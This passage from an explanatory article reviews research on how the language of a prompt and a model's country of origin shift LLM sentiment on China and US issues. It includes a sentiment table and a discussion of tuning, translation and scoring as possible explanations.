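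Using two scripts largely rules out translation as an explanation, but it doesn't separate the effects of censorship from those of culture. Writers in Taiwan might criticise the Communist Party more than writers in Shanghai even if nobody censored either group. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they don't know what text the models were trained on.

### Language or country of origin?

The language of a question might affect a model's sentiment less than who built the model does. Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the two effects in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They clustered 13,374 news articles by content and chose 60 issues from the clusters, 30 from US news about China and 30 from Chinese news about the United States. They put each issue into 100 realistic writing requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", with three framings in each of two languages, for a total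 of 36,000 prompts per model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response as positive, neutral or negative about the issue, with two degrees of positive and negative. The table subtracts the share of negative responses from the share of positive ones, in percentage points:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
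| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China issues, every model was much more positive in Chinese, whichever country it came from. On US issues, only the Chinese models were less positive in Chinese, so these totals only partly support Lim and Röttger's conclusion that Chinese prompts disfavour the United States. The American models were slightly more positive in Chinese, perhaps partly because some of the "US" issues are really about China, including its panda diplomacy and its cooperation with Russia.

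The researchers compared the two influences using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of labels differ but not in which direction. Averaged over the issues, the divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin, a statistically significant but small difference. Language mattered more for issues such as Xi's approach to governance, and origin for issues such as US influence in Latin America. With only two models per country, differences by origin may also reflect the habits of particular companies.

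In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found that language outweighed the choice of model by a much larger margin. They collected about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics from 11 models in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against a position. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did.

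The models also shifted in similar ways. The average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Developers train on much of the same web text, which would produce this similarity. The embeddings used in the measurement could also contribute. If they represent neutral text differently in different languages, all 11 models would show the same false shift.

### Tuning, translation and scoring

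Training text is the best-supported cause of the gap for China, but nobody has measured how much of a commercial model's gap it explains. The strongest alternative explanation is later tuning. When Waight and colleagues repeated their experiment with the tuning examples translated into Chinese, the extra news text had a smaller effect on answers in Chinese. Tuning in a language can therefore weaken the training text's effect on answers in that language. If developers tune their models mainly in English, some of the gap may exist because they corrected the English answers more thoroughly.

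Tuning may also explain differences that don't depend on language. In a separate comparison, Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of questions, in both English and Chinese. Chinese companies must follow content rules that cover some political topics, so deliberate tuning is a plausible reason, although the two models also learned from different text.

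However, a model's country of origin doesn't determine its answer. For example, in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, citing the United Nations, journalists and researchers.

Translation and scoring are less convincing explanations for the main result. The nine raters saw both answers in one language, so the 75.3% could not have come from a scorer that favors Chinese text, which may have distorted Żatuchin's results on brands. Translation could have made an answer sound milder, but the design used translations in both directions, and the questions about other countries showed no overall preference for Chinese answers. In the later tests, the researchers used human labels to correct the automatic judge's errors for a sample of comparisons,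 and the estimates barely changed. Lim and Röttger's scorer was also about equally accurate in English and Chinese, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.80 against human labels.

These checks are weaker for smaller languages. In the 37-country audit, GPT-4o both translated the questions and judged half of the systems. The researchers tested its translations by translating questions out of English and back, and excluded the languages it translated badly. A translation can pass that test and still use a word that is warmer or colder than the English one.

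### When language changes only the size of the bias

Other audits found that the language of the prompt made less difference. In the name-swap audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, the language changed the size of the biases but not their direction. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated prompts about pairs of countries, such as the United States and China, into Russian, French and Chinese, and found only marginal differences from English.

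Filip and colleagues also presented their statements about the war in Ukrainian and in Russian. This barely affected the ratings, while prompts that mentioned citizenship had a stronger effect. But only the statements were in Ukrainian or Russian, so this was a weaker test than asking the whole question in either language.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Waight and colleagues, because the tasks differ. A model has to decide what to mention when it answers an open question, but not when it labels a supplied sentence. The texts it learned from in each language may lead it to mention different facts, as with the rural children and city schools.

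In broader political tests, the direction of the bias can also change with the language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average stances on a scale where 0 is neutral, including −2.49 in Portuguese, −1.10 in English, +1.18 in Amharic and +1.22 in Northern Sotho, all significantly different from 0.

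Some apparent reversals are noise. With 62 statements per language, the margin of error for most averages was close to one point, so the true French average, measured at −0.15, could easily be positive. The averages for Amharic and Northern Sotho are less likely to be due to chance, but models are trained on little text in either language, so their scores could differ because they misinterpret some of the statements, even if their underlying sentiment is the same.
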